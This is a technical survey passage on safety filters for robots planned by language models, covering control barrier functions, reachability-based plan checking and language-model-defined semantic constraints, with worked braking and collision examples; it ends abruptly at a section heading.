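# Safety Envelopes and Risk-Aware Planning for Robots Run by Language Models

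## How language-model robots work and what a safety envelope proves

A language-model robot takes instructions in ordinary language and uses a large language model, or a network built around one, to turn them into movement. Someone says "bring me the blue cup", the model produces the actions, and motors carry them out. Nobody had to write a program for blue cups in that kitchen, but nobody has checked the resulting motion either. The safety envelope is an older idea from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer physical systems. An engineer defines a set of safe states and proves that a robot that starts in the set never leaves it. Much recent work in robotics tries to combine language-model control with this kind of proof.

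### From an instruction to the motors

A robot run by a language model has several layers. The instruction at the top goes to a planner, a language model with or without vision, which turns it into a sequence of robot actions or a program. A skill or a policy then carries out each action. A skill is a ready-made routine, such as "grasp this object", and a policy is a function, usually a trained network, that maps sensor readings to the next motion. The controller at the bottom converts target positions or speeds into motor commands and corrects them using the joint sensors. Designs differ mainly in how many of these layers the language model takes over.

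In the oldest design, the language model only picks steps. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts SayCan, a Google system from 2022, among the early robots that used a language model as a high-level planner. The model chose the next skill from a list, and separately built skills moved the arm. A planner of this kind makes one decision per skill, so if each skill takes ten seconds, as picking up a cup might, the model makes six decisions a minute. The skill determines everything the robot does in between.

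A coding agent has more freedom, because it controls the robot by writing and running programs that call perception and motion tools. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for such agents with 187 tasks. In each turn, the agent receives observations and writes one Python program, which runs to completion before the next turn. A program may call one tool to find an object from a text description and another to solve inverse kinematics, the problem of finding joint angles that put the gripper at a chosen point. The agent names a target, and a motion planner works out the path and can check it for collisions. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark of 25 manipulation tasks, the model likewise plans and chooses targets, while fixed infrastructure handles inverse kinematics, motion planning and low-level control. Such a collision check is useful, but if it relies on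 one snapshot of the scene, it can't rule out a collision with a person who walks in afterwards.

Agents of this type can now run a whole task on real hardware, but slowly. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a six-joint arm and left every observation and motion request to the model. The model succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations. Successful trials averaged 37.9 minutes for turning six dice to a given number and 11.1 minutes for throwing an object at a target. A variant that groups consecutive operations into one request cut the throw to 3.6 minutes, because the arm goes through more steps between the model's decisions. A failed measurement or an unexpected motion stops a group of operations early. The arm's controller runs independently of the model's inference, so the arm can move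 while the model is still computing.

Vision-language-action models have no separate planner. Each is a trained policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to motion commands. It decides far more often than a separate planner would, though still slowly by the standards of control engineering. *UniFS* (2026), which proposes a faster architecture, puts the usual rate at 1 to 10 decisions a second (hertz, or Hz). *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a study of robotic endoscopy, measured 5.2 Hz for OpenVLA, a widely used open model. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculated higher upper limits for π0, a model with 2.7 billion parameters: 19 Hz on a Jetson Thor, an Nvidia computer small enough for a robot to carry, and 32 Hz on a desktop graphics card. A well-tuned implementation on the desktop card reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. Larger models are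 slower, and a hypothetical version with 16.7 billion parameters would reach only 2.1 Hz on the Jetson.

Most of these models make up for the low rate by predicting a chunk of future actions at once, which *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes as the de facto standard. In the simplest version, the robot carries out the whole chunk without looking again, an interval that Li and colleagues call a visual "blind spot". Its length depends on the design. In *EndoVLA-OOV*, a chunk holds 20 actions and the motors receive 20 a second, so a full chunk would last one second, but a new prediction replaces the remaining actions after about 70 milliseconds. Other designs split the network in two. *NebulaVLA* (2026) runs a semantic planner at about 10 Hz above an action model at about 20 Hz.

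A robot moving at 0.8 m/s, a slow walking pace, travels 16 cm between decisions made at 5 Hz, 80 cm during a one-second chunk, and 8 m during a ten-second skill. Whatever keeps it away from a person has to act more often than the language model does, which is the practical reason for putting the protection lower down, next to the controller.

### The barrier condition

The proof needs a model of how the robot moves. Its state, written x, is the list of numbers that, together with the commands, fixes what happens next: position, heading and speed for a wheeled robot, joint angles and joint velocities for an arm. The command is u. Control engineers usually work with control-affine dynamics,

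ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the part of the motion that happens whatever the command, and g(x) says how strongly the command acts. The command enters linearly, which will matter shortly.

To define the safe set, or safety envelope, someone chooses a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside it, so the set contains all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. The set is forward invariant if every motion that starts in it stays in it. Control theorists define safety as forward invariance, so a robot can be provably safe in this sense and still cause damage that h does not account for.

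For the set to be invariant, the commands must keep h from falling on the set's edge, that is, ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this condition to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. It is exact but awkward to use, because it doesn't constrain the robot until it reaches the edge, and a controller that waits until then has to switch abruptly. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere is too strict, because the robot could then never move closer to the edge, even to approach a table it has to clear.

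Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, settled on a condition in between:

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge not at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a constant gain γ. Then h can shrink no faster than exponential decay, so that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), and a quantity that starts positive and decays exponentially never reaches zero. That inequality is the core of the safety proof.

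To turn the condition into a rule about commands, apply the chain rule. The rate of change of h is its gradient times the rate of change of the state, so the condition reads

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

A function h is a control barrier function if in every state at least one available command satisfies this inequality. Ames and colleagues show in their 2019 survey that if h is a control barrier function and its gradient is nonzero on the edge of the safe set, then any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the set forward invariant. If noise pushes the state slightly outside the set, obeying the inequality drives it back. Conversely, if the set is closed and bounded and some smooth controller can keep the robot inside it, then h is a control barrier function, so for such sets the condition is no stricter than necessary.

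Usually many commands satisfy the inequality, and the one to send is the one closest to what the planner or policy wanted. Call that original request the nominal command, k(x). The filter solves

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance and the control-affine form makes the constraint linear in u. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) notes that such a problem has exactly one solution. With a single constraint and no limits on u, a formula gives that solution. The filter computes the margin s = ∇h·(f + gk) + α(h). If s is zero or positive, it sends the nominal command k unchanged. If s is negative, it sends k − s·pᵀ/‖p‖², where p = ∇h·g, which makes the smallest change to k that brings the margin back to zero. A computer can do this in every control cycle while the language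 model is still working on its next decision.

A safety filter passes safe commands unchanged and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the nearest safe command. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues place the filter directly before the robot. A human operator or a learned policy issues a command, software converts it to joint velocities, and the filter certifies those velocities before the arm receives them. The proof holds whether the command comes from a person, a neural network or a random number generator, which explains much of the filter's appeal to people who work with language models.

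### A robot that approaches a person

Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards someone who is standing still, and must stay at least 0.5 m away. The state is the distance d in metres, the command is the speed of approach u, and the dynamics are ḋ = −u. The safe set follows from h = d − 0.5, whose rate of change is −u. With a gain of 2 per second the barrier condition is −u ≥ −2(d − 0.5), or

u ≤ 2(d − 0.5).

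If the planner requests a steady 0.8 m/s, the request passes at d = 1.5 m, where the limit is 2 m/s. The limit falls to 0.8 m/s at 0.9 m, and the filter intervenes from there on. At 0.7 m, it cuts the command to 0.4 m/s. The remaining distance to 0.5 m halves about every 0.35 seconds, so one second after the first intervention the robot is at 0.55 m, moving slowly toward 0.5 m but never reaching it.

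All of this assumes that the robot reaches a commanded speed instantly, but real robots have mass, so their speed takes time to change. At 0.9 m, the filter's speed limit is falling at 1.6 m/s². If the brakes can deliver only 1 m/s², the robot cannot slow down as quickly as the limit falls.

If the person steps out from behind a door, the distance may suddenly be 0.7 m while the robot is still moving at 0.8 m/s. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 0.32 m, but the robot has only 0.2 m before it enters the forbidden zone. Even with full braking, it stops 0.38 m from the person, 12 cm inside the zone, although the state counted as safe when the person appeared, with h = 0.2. The set d ≥ 0.5 is therefore not invariant for this robot, and no filter can make it invariant, because no command that the brakes can execute would stop the robot in time.

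The filter can fail even without a surprise. It first intervenes when the gap h equals v/2, but the robot needs v²/2 metres to stop, so an undisturbed approach is safe only at speeds up to 1 m/s. At 2 m/s, the filter intervenes when the gap is 1 m, but the robot needs 2 m to stop. The original speed of 0.8 m/s happened to be below the limit.

The remedy is to put speed into the state and shrink the set:

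d − 0.5 − v²/2a ≥ 0.

The left side is the distance that would be left over after full braking. For the robot at 0.7 m and 0.8 m/s it is −0.12, so that state is now correctly counted as unsafe. The fastest safe speed at 0.7 m is 0.63 m/s. The new set is invariant because, under full braking, the distance shrinks exactly as fast as the stopping distance. The left side therefore stays constant, and the robot always has at least one command that keeps it inside the set. With the same gain of 2, a filter built on this set starts to slow the robot at 1.22 m instead of 0.9 m and never requires more braking than the robot can deliver.

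The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues gives a general form of this construction. It starts from an allowed set, the states in which nothing bad is happening, and a fallback such as a swerve or rapid deceleration. Each state's score is the lowest safety margin the robot would reach if it began the fallback immediately. States with a non-negative score form the safe set, which lies inside the allowed set and is often strictly smaller. Under mild conditions the score is a valid control barrier function, and the fallback always satisfies the barrier condition. If the designer skips this step and adds the actuator limits to the quadratic program as constraints, the safety constraint and the limits can conflict, leaving the program with no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) develops tests for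 this failure in the linear case.

The states from which a robot can stay safe are therefore only some of the states in which it has not yet collided, and only this smaller set gives any assurance about the next second. The difference between the two sets grows with the square of the speed. A check that covers only present distances, or only whether each waypoint of a plan is free of obstacles, tests for the larger set.

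Even the corrected proof depends on assumptions that invariance theorems do not establish. The dynamics must be right, the robot must start inside the set, the brakes must perform as modeled, and h must be the right choice. The example also assumes exact, immediate knowledge of d, which no sensor provides, and a person who stands still once in view.

### Other vocabulary for safety

A reachable set contains all the states the robot could be in after a given plan, allowing for noise and model error. If the robot above starts at 1.5 m and drives for half a second at 0.8 m/s, give or take 0.1, its distance will be between 1.05 and 1.15 m, which is the reachable set at that moment. A plan is safe if no reachable set along the way contains a forbidden state. This method applies to a language model's plan as well as to any other, but it takes heavy computation for complicated machines. Ames and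 colleagues presented barrier functions in 2016 partly to avoid that computation.

A failsafe manoeuvre is a fallback that is known to keep the robot safe, such as braking to a stop. It must end in a state where the robot can safely stay. Most wheeled robots can stand still, but a drone that cuts its motors in flight will fall. Many methods let the robot start the next part of its plan only if a failsafe manoeuvre would still be available at the end of that part, as in the braking example.

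Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and time. An engineer can use operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to write "never A while B" as "always not (A and B)", or "A before B" as "not B until A". Software can then test a plan against the formula automatically. The rule that a barrier function enforces, "always h ≥ 0", is the simplest formula of this kind. Engineers can also use temporal logic to specify what the robot must achieve, and to write rules about order that can't be expressed as a set of distances, such as switching off the stove before leaving the kitchen.

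A chance constraint allows a robot some probability of leaving the safe set, but keeps it below a stated limit. Suppose the distance sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. To be 99% sure that the true distance is at least 0.5 m, the robot needs a reading of about 0.62 m. A 1% risk at each of 100 independent moments gives a 63% risk of at least one violation, so a chance constraint means little unless its author specifies whether the limit applies to a single moment or the whole journey.

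All of these tools require forbidden states to be specified numerically, but household rules seldom are. A semantic constraint is a safety rule that depends on what objects are or what is happening, not only on the objects' shape and position. Brunke and colleagues give the example of a cup of water, which should not pass above a laptop even though the space there is empty and a dry sponge may cross it freely. To enforce such a rule, the robot needs grounding, the link between a word such as "laptop" and an object or region it has measured.

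### Four positions and two disputes

Researchers have taken four positions on how to combine a language model with guarantees of this kind. Some treat the planner as untrusted and put a fixed envelope beneath it, which an engineer designs in advance and no instruction can alter. Others have the language model write the envelope, arguing that a fixed one doesn't account for hazards such as laptops or wet floors. A third group checks the plan before the robot moves, against temporal-logic rules or a prediction of where the plan leads, and sends it back if it fails. A fourth has the planner weigh risk itself, so that it is less likely to propose dangerous plans. Many systems combine two of these approaches, and researchers disagree mostly about which part should be chiefly responsible for safety. The disagreement depends on two questions. The first is what happens when the filter and the plan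 conflict. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a filter can keep the safe set invariant and still prevent the nominal controller from reaching its goal, leaving the robot stopped somewhere nobody intended. The second is whether the proofs still hold with real sensing, bodies and delays, since each proof assumes that the robot knows the current state.

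## A fixed safe set beneath an untrusted planner

One way to make a language-model robot safe is to use a safety argument that doesn't depend on the language model. If the proof's assumptions hold, a fixed safety filter beneath the planner keeps the robot in the safe set even when the planner misreads an instruction, gives two different answers to the same question, or follows the orders of someone who wants to cause damage.

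A fixed safe set is attractive because language models are hard to verify and easy to disrupt. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was sensitive to prompt wording, and that some wordings could stop it from planning successfully at all. The paper also cites earlier research in which small adversarial changes to prompts or sensor data reduced performance by 19% to 29%. Nobody can test every wording, but a filter is much smaller than a language model, with equations that fit on a page, and engineers can verify it once for each robot instead of once for each model, prompt and instruction.

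The safe set can also stay the same when the planner changes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies this modularity as the advantage of the design. In 2025, for example, Hafez and colleagues corrected a language model's unsafe plans with a procedure from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022), where it had run beneath an agent trained by trial and error. A better planner would need fewer corrections, but the safety proof would be the same.

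### Reachable sets from recorded motion

Hafez and colleagues asked GPT-4o to drive a small wheeled robot to a goal. The prompt contains the robot's position and heading, distance readings from a laser scanner, and the distance to the goal. The model returns a plan of a few steps, each with a forward speed and a turning speed. A safety layer then calculates where the plan could take the robot and changes the plan if any of those places overlaps an obstacle. It sends only the first step to the robot, and then the cycle repeats.

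Reachable sets are usually calculated from equations of motion. But precise equations for a real robot are hard to get, and a proof based on the wrong equations doesn't guarantee safety. The researchers therefore use recorded data, which they collect by driving the robot through an empty space for 600 steps and storing each step's command and the state before and after it.

The software represents each reachable set as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₚ called generators:

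Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every β between −1 and 1 }.

A zonotope is an interval on a line, and in a plane it is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn. Zonotopes are popular because the two operations needed for reachability take little computation. The computer applies a linear map by multiplying the centre and the generators by a matrix. It adds two independent uncertainties by adding the centres and joining the lists of generators.

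For each step of the plan, the software fits a linear model to the recordings around the planned state and command, and applies that model to the current set. Treating the model as exact makes the resulting set too small, so the software widens it by a bound on the random disturbance in one step and by the range of errors the model makes on the recordings. This still doesn't account for the model's errors at states and commands between the recorded ones, which the robot may encounter.

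The method uses a Lipschitz constant to bound outcomes that were not recorded. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If every possible state and command lies within a distance δ of a recorded one, its outcome cannot differ much from the recorded outcome. The method allows for this difference by adding a box that extends Lδ/2 in both directions along each dimension. With L = 1 and δ = 0.02, for example, the box adds 1 cm on each side. The method computes L and δ separately for each dimension, because a single pair of values would make the box larger than necessary and the filter too cautious. The widened set becomes the starting point for the next step, so uncertainty accumulates along the plan.

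### Testing and repairing a plan

Suppose the robot moves along a straight line. Its plan is three steps of 0.1 m, and the total error is at most 0.02 m per step. After one step it is between 0.08 and 0.12 m from the start, after two between 0.16 and 0.24 m, and after three between 0.24 and 0.36 m. A box with its near face at 0.35 m overlaps the third interval. The robot would probably stop short of the box, since the planned endpoint is 0.30 m, but the filter rejects the plan because a collision is possible.

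To detect an overlap, the software scales both sets about their centres by a common factor v and solves a linear program to find the smallest v at which they touch. If v is 1 or less, the sets overlap at full size. If the box is 0.2 m deep, its centre is at 0.45 m and it extends 0.10 m either way. The sets touch when 0.30 + 0.06v = 0.45 − 0.10v, which gives v = 0.94, so the plan fails.

The software also uses v to repair the plan. It calculates how v depends on each command, changes the commands in the direction that increases v, and resets any command that exceeds the robot's limits to the nearest permitted value. In the example, shortening the steps to 0.09 m puts the third interval at 0.21 to 0.33 m and raises v to 1.13, so the repaired plan passes. (The printed algorithm subtracts the gradient, which with a positive step size would push the set further into the obstacle. This is presumably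 a sign error.) The software tests the repaired plan before accepting it, so a poor repair can waste time but cannot get an unsafe plan accepted.

If the software finds no safe plan within one time step, the robot continues with the last plan that passed. Every accepted plan must end in a failsafe manoeuvre, here braking to a stop, so a robot that receives no new plan comes to rest. The safety layer has to supply this stop because a plan that follows the prompt never includes one. The prompt tells the model to choose forward speeds between 0.1 and 0.5 m/s, a range the researchers set to keep it from answering zero.

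### The proof and what it assumes

The proof is by induction. At the start, the robot is in a safe state and can brake and stay there. Suppose it has a safe plan at some step. If the software produces a new plan that passes the test, that plan is safe because the calculated sets contain every state the robot could reach, the test finds every overlap, and the plan ends in a stop. If the software fails to produce one, the old plan is still available and still safe. In both cases the robot has a safe plan at the next step, and therefore at every later step. In this proof, the language model only supplies the numbers being tested.

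Each part of this argument depends on an assumption about the world. The old plan is still safe only if the obstacles haven't moved since the software tested it. Hafez and colleagues assume that obstacles stay still during a run and point to other reachability methods for moving ones. This is the most restrictive assumption in a home or a warehouse, where the most important obstacles are people.

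They also assume that the robot senses all obstacles instantly. If its sensors have a limited range, engineers can use its top speed and braking distance to calculate how far it must see. The spacing between sensor readings also matters. The simulated laser scanner in their tests took one reading every 5 degrees, which leaves gaps of about 9 cm at one metre, wide enough to miss a chair leg.

The disturbance in each step must stay within a known bound. This is a strong requirement, because a normally distributed disturbance has no bound, and a wheel that slips on a wet floor can produce a larger error than any in the recordings. The robot must also respond to a command in the same way wherever it is, so that recordings from an empty floor apply next to the furniture. A ramp or a thick rug would break this assumption.

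The Lipschitz bound is harder to check. The researchers estimate L from the recordings and assume that they have enough of them. Apart from the effect of noise, the steepest change in a finite sample can't exceed the steepest change possible, so the estimate tends to be too low, and underestimating L is dangerous. Spread evenly over heading, forward speed and turning speed, 600 steps would provide only about eight values of each. The word "formal" in the paper's title is correct for the theorem, but whether the theorem applies to a particular robot is an empirical question that depends partly on how well the data were collected.

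Finally, the calculated sets describe the robot only at the end of each step. In the example above, a thin board at 0.14 m would lie between the first interval, which ends at 0.12 m, and the second, which begins at 0.16 m. The robot would hit the board, but the test would not detect the collision. Engineers can fix this by enlarging the obstacles in the test or by calculating sets that cover the robot's positions throughout each step.

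None of these assumptions is about the planner. Defenders of a fixed safe set can therefore reply that engineers already know how to test brakes, measure sensor errors and add margins, but nobody knows how to bound the errors of a language model.

### The tests on TurtleBot3 and JetRacer

Hafez and colleagues tested the method on one simulated robot and one physical robot. They simulated a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled research robot, in Gazebo, where it drove among cubes in one environment and through a furnished house in the other. They also used a physical JetRacer, a small self-driving car, which drove to a target in a laboratory with several obstacles while ten motion-capture cameras tracked its position and heading.

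The filter was at least three times as fast as the planner in every configuration the researchers timed. With three obstacles, it could run 25 checks a second on an ordinary laptop processor for a three-step plan, 10 for a five-step plan and about 6 for a ten-step plan. With five obstacles, the rates for the same plan lengths were 12.5, 6 and 4.5. GPT-4o could deliver at most 1.5 plans a second, which the researchers calculated from OpenAI's limit on tokens per minute.

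They also compared the method with an older filter that looks only one step ahead. The older filter needed 0.5 m between the robot and any obstacle, and the robot still collided in some cases. Looking several steps ahead takes more computation, but it let the robot pass within 0.1 m of obstacles. This helps in a furnished room, where a robot that needs half a metre on each side can't get through most gaps.

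The paper reports no collisions with the new filter, but its tables don't give the number of runs. Even with no collisions in 30 independent runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. The paper also doesn't report how often the filter changed a plan, or how GPT-4o performed with no filter, so a run without a collision could mean that the filter prevented one or that the model's plan was already safe.

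A demonstration of this kind can show that the calculation is fast enough for a real control loop, that the sets are narrow enough for the robot to move, and that no assumption failed badly enough to cause a collision during the test. It cannot confirm the theorem, which depends on its proof. The JetRacer result supports all three claims for one small car in a room with nearly perfect tracking. The TurtleBot3 results support only the first two, because they come from a simulator, which does not test whether the assumptions match a physical robot.

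### Letting the model choose among safe options

Engineers can fix more than one safe set in advance by preparing several controller settings, proving each one safe, and letting the language model choose among them. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a robot arm that works next to people. A language model turns one instruction into a sequence of actions, Python functions that score how well a motion suits the user, and the settings of a safety controller.

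The controller has three modes. In one, the arm comes to a complete stop before a person could touch it. Another allows contact at low speed, and the third makes the arm yield so that contact forces stay small. The model can only choose from sets of limits that the engineers defined. The most cautious of the three sets in the user study allows joint speeds up to 0.25 rad/s and contact at up to 0.05 m/s. The fastest allows 2.0 rad/s and 0.2 m/s. If the model picks the fastest set for a nervous beginner, the person may be uncomfortable, but the arm still can't touch them at more than 0.2 m/s.

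In the study, 18 people, 16 of them with experience in robotics, took a screwdriver from a real robot arm. Of these participants, 94% preferred the system to a baseline that considered only whether the task would succeed, and 83% agreed that it took their preferences into account. These figures concern comfort and cooperation. They don't show whether a language model can choose a suitable safety mode, because the researchers fixed the controller settings in the prompt and the participants selected the speed. Half chose the middle speed, half chose the fastest, and nobody chose the slowest. A query to the model, a version of GPT-4, took 29 seconds on average, which is far too slow to protect a moving hand. The controller provides that protection without waiting for the model.

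One example in the paper shows what the guarantee does not cover. A user asks not to be hit by the tip of the screwdriver. If the language model chooses the mode that stops the arm before any contact, the controller's proof covers the request. The model could instead choose the mode that allows slow contact and write a scoring function that favours motions with the tip pointing away. The controller still limits the speed in that case, but its proof does not distinguish a screwdriver tip from a rubber ball, so the direction of the tip depends on the language model's code.

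### The same idea in traffic

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies a fixed check to cars. A language model reads a description of the traffic and ranks three actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". Software translates each action into a temporal-logic formula and calculates which states the car can reach while performing the action without hitting anything. If this set becomes empty before the end of the planning period, the software rejects the action and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows a failsafe trajectory.

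Their case study starts with a car approaching an intersection at 7.7 m/s with an instruction to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate and move to the right-hand lane. The set for that action was empty after 2.4 seconds, because the predicted positions of the vehicle ahead covered every remaining state. The second choice, to change lanes at the same speed, also failed. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed, but when the researchers added three German traffic rules to the check, it failed as well. The car was already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another of the rules forbids, so the system fell back on a full stop.

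Lin and colleagues check whether any safe way to perform the action exists, whereas the filter from Hafez and colleagues checks whether anything could go wrong under a given plan. Both methods calculate a slightly oversized set, which makes the filter more cautious but makes Lin and colleagues' check more permissive. In their check, an empty set proves that the action is unsafe, but a non-empty set doesn't quite prove that it is safe. The long-term guarantee therefore comes from the failsafe trajectory, which the software computes in parallel and which ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

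Their simulations give the clearest evidence of what a fixed safe set contributes, because the researchers varied which states were forbidden and kept the same planner, with GPT-4o as the language model. In one version, the filter assumed that other vehicles would continue in the most likely way. Without traffic rules in the check, the car avoided collisions in 73% to 83% of runs, depending on the road and traffic density. In the lightest traffic, it did worse than DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without such a check, which avoided collisions in 93% of runs. In another version, the filter allowed for everything the other vehicles could do within assumed physical and legal limits, and the car completed every run without a collision in all three settings.

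Each setting had 30 runs, but they came from ten starting situations repeated three times, so they carry less information than 30 independent runs. The results also come only from simulation. The simulated car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer in the researchers' timing tests, and traffic on a real road would keep moving during that time. The safety check took 0.033 seconds. The software could check all 12 combinations of actions in less time than the model took to suggest three, so the model contributes by judging which safe action suits the situation.

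With the wider predictions but no traffic rules, the car drove almost as far in light traffic as it did under DiLu, 114 m against 117 m. Adding the rules cut the distance to 86 m and raised the share of time steps spent in failsafe braking from 4% to 26%. The researchers attribute this mainly to simulations that began with the cars already too close together. A later section returns to filters that block the task.

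### Hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that a fixed safe set covers only the hazards its designers thought of. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that a filter's guarantee is no better than its safe set, its model and its assumptions about uncertainty. A robot that stays 10 cm from every obstacle can still bring somebody the wrong medicine. It can also carry a full cup over a laptop, as in the example from Brunke and colleagues.

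Such a hazard can be as ordinary as a staircase. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed the plan filter, extended the method to a four-legged robot with a camera and a small car without one. The new filter approves a motion only if the reachable set avoids all obstacles, avoids the other robot, and lies entirely inside a corridor of floor that counts as safe to cross. In one scenario, the four-legged robot faced a descending staircase. No object stood in its way, so the obstacle test passed in all 361 decision cycles, and only the corridor condition kept the robot from approaching the stairs. The 2025 filter tests only for obstacles, so it would have approved the motion unless someone had entered the staircase as an obstacle.

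Over all four scenarios, the new filter withheld motion in 60.2% of 1,953 cycles. Dwedar and colleagues argue that a system without a filter would have carried out the language model's proposal each time. The count probably exaggerates the number of separate bad proposals. The cycles cover only 65 seconds, and the paper's estimate for one full pass through both models and the filter is 1.2 seconds. If the passes run one after another, the models had time for about 54 proposals, and most of the cycles rechecked an earlier one. The staircase result doesn't depend on this count, because it concerns what each test would have approved.

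A fixed set can handle the staircase if it lists what is permitted instead of what is forbidden, so that anything unrecognised counts as unsafe. A simple downward-facing sensor can also detect stairs without a language model, as robot vacuum cleaners have long done. Both approaches work for hazards that engineers can anticipate and measure, but neither helps much with the laptop, because whether a robot may pass over it depends on what the robot is carrying. A list of permitted places also makes the robot stop more often. In the office scenario, the filter still withheld motion in 43.6% of cycles with a clear path and nobody in the way.

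A person or a program also has to draw the permitted region. In the staircase experiment, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL did this by describing the scene from the robot's camera, and ordinary software then converted the description into distances. A second language model used the same description to propose the next action. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns about this arrangement because a filter that shares a corrupted camera stream or map with the planner can fail at the same moment and for the same reason. If Qwen2.5-VL had described the stairs as floor, the planner could have proposed walking onto them, and the filter would have checked that proposal against a permitted region that included the stairs.

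## Letting the language model define the safe set

In the staircase experiment, a vision-language model helped draw the region that the filter enforced. Other researchers give the model this job deliberately, because many hazards come from what an object means. A wet floor sign is easy to steer around, but the danger is the floor beside it. A row of traffic cones closes off an area even when the gaps are wide enough to drive through. The cup of water above the laptop is another example.

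No engineer can write down all such cases. Brunke and colleagues work with a list of 200 object categories and 12 spatial relations, such as "above" and "around". If the robot could hold an object from any category near an object from any category, somebody would have to judge 480,000 combinations, without counting differences such as whether a cup is full. The right answer can also change from hour to hour. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hallway where a robot should drive differently when the hallway is crowded or during an emergency. A language model has been trained on enough text about spills, fires and manners to give a plausible answer for nearly any combination.

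People could supply the rules instead. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a navigation filter that uses templates prepared in advance to turn a user's spoken or written restrictions into constraints. But the user has to know the building and think of the hazard. Someone who asks a robot to put coffee next to a laptop may not think about a spill. According to *HomeGuard* (2026), risks like this, where the surroundings make a harmless instruction dangerous, are much harder to identify than openly destructive instructions.

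### A semantic filter for a robot arm

Brunke and colleagues built their filter for a seven-joint arm. The filter starts from a map of the scene, made from 50 to 200 depth-camera images. Software cuts each image into objects, and CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, gives each object the closest of 200 labels. The map stores each object as a labelled point cloud, a cluster of measured points on its surface.

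GPT-4o then receives a description of the scene and the names of the held object and one nearby object. It answers narrow questions, such as whether it is unsafe to hold the cup above the laptop, whether the arm should take extra care near the laptop, and whether the gripper may rotate. The researchers ask each spatial question several times and take the majority answer.

An answer such as "laptop, above" has to become a function h. The software copies the laptop's point cloud, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth closed shape, called a superquadric, around both. In the simplest case this is an ellipsoid, with

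h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1,

where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the shape, and a, b and c are its half-widths. Since h is negative inside the shape, the column of air above the laptop becomes forbidden. Other exponents give shapes closer to a box.

A request for extra care changes α but not the safe set. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced α(h) = h² with h²/4. At h = 0.5, this lowers the fastest permitted decrease in h from 0.25 to 0.0625 per second, so the arm approaches the same boundary more slowly.

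Brunke and colleagues add the rule against tilting a cup to the quadratic program as a penalty rather than a strict limit, because a strict limit could leave the program with no solution. The penalty reduced the gripper's median rotation speed by 75%. But the filter can still accept some tilt if the other terms outweigh the penalty, so the invariance proof covers the cup's position but not whether it stays upright.

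The filter runs 45 times a second and also enforces collision constraints and joint limits. In the main test, an operator steered the arm by remote control through eight combinations of scene and held object, with 40 trajectories for each method. With a cup of water among books and no filter, the arm broke at least one constraint in 70% of time steps. A filter that only prevented collisions reduced this to 65%, and the semantic filter reduced it to zero. With the semantic filter, the arm also broke no constraints in the other seven combinations. In a real kitchen, trained policies directed the arm to put a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove, and the filter kept it out of both forbidden regions. The filter didn't slow down operators moving bottles, who completed 132 transports an hour with it and 120 without it.

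A violation in these tests means that the arm entered a region that GPT-4o had declared unsafe or broke a geometric limit. The zero violations therefore show that the filter enforces the model's rules on real hardware. To test the rules, the researchers wrote a separate set of more than 50 correct constraints. When they asked about one object and relation at a time, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct. By their standard, the other 40% closed off space unnecessarily. When they asked for everything at once, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct constraints, and only 29% of those it produced were correct. They had adjusted the prompt until it performed well on this dataset, so GPT-4o would probably find fewer than 99% in an unfamiliar kitchen.

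Other filters work similarly. *VLSA* (2025) describes AEGIS, which builds a barrier for a vision-language-action model from the instruction and the camera image. SAFER combines a separate safety model with control barrier functions, according to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026).

### How CORE turns a picture into a safe set

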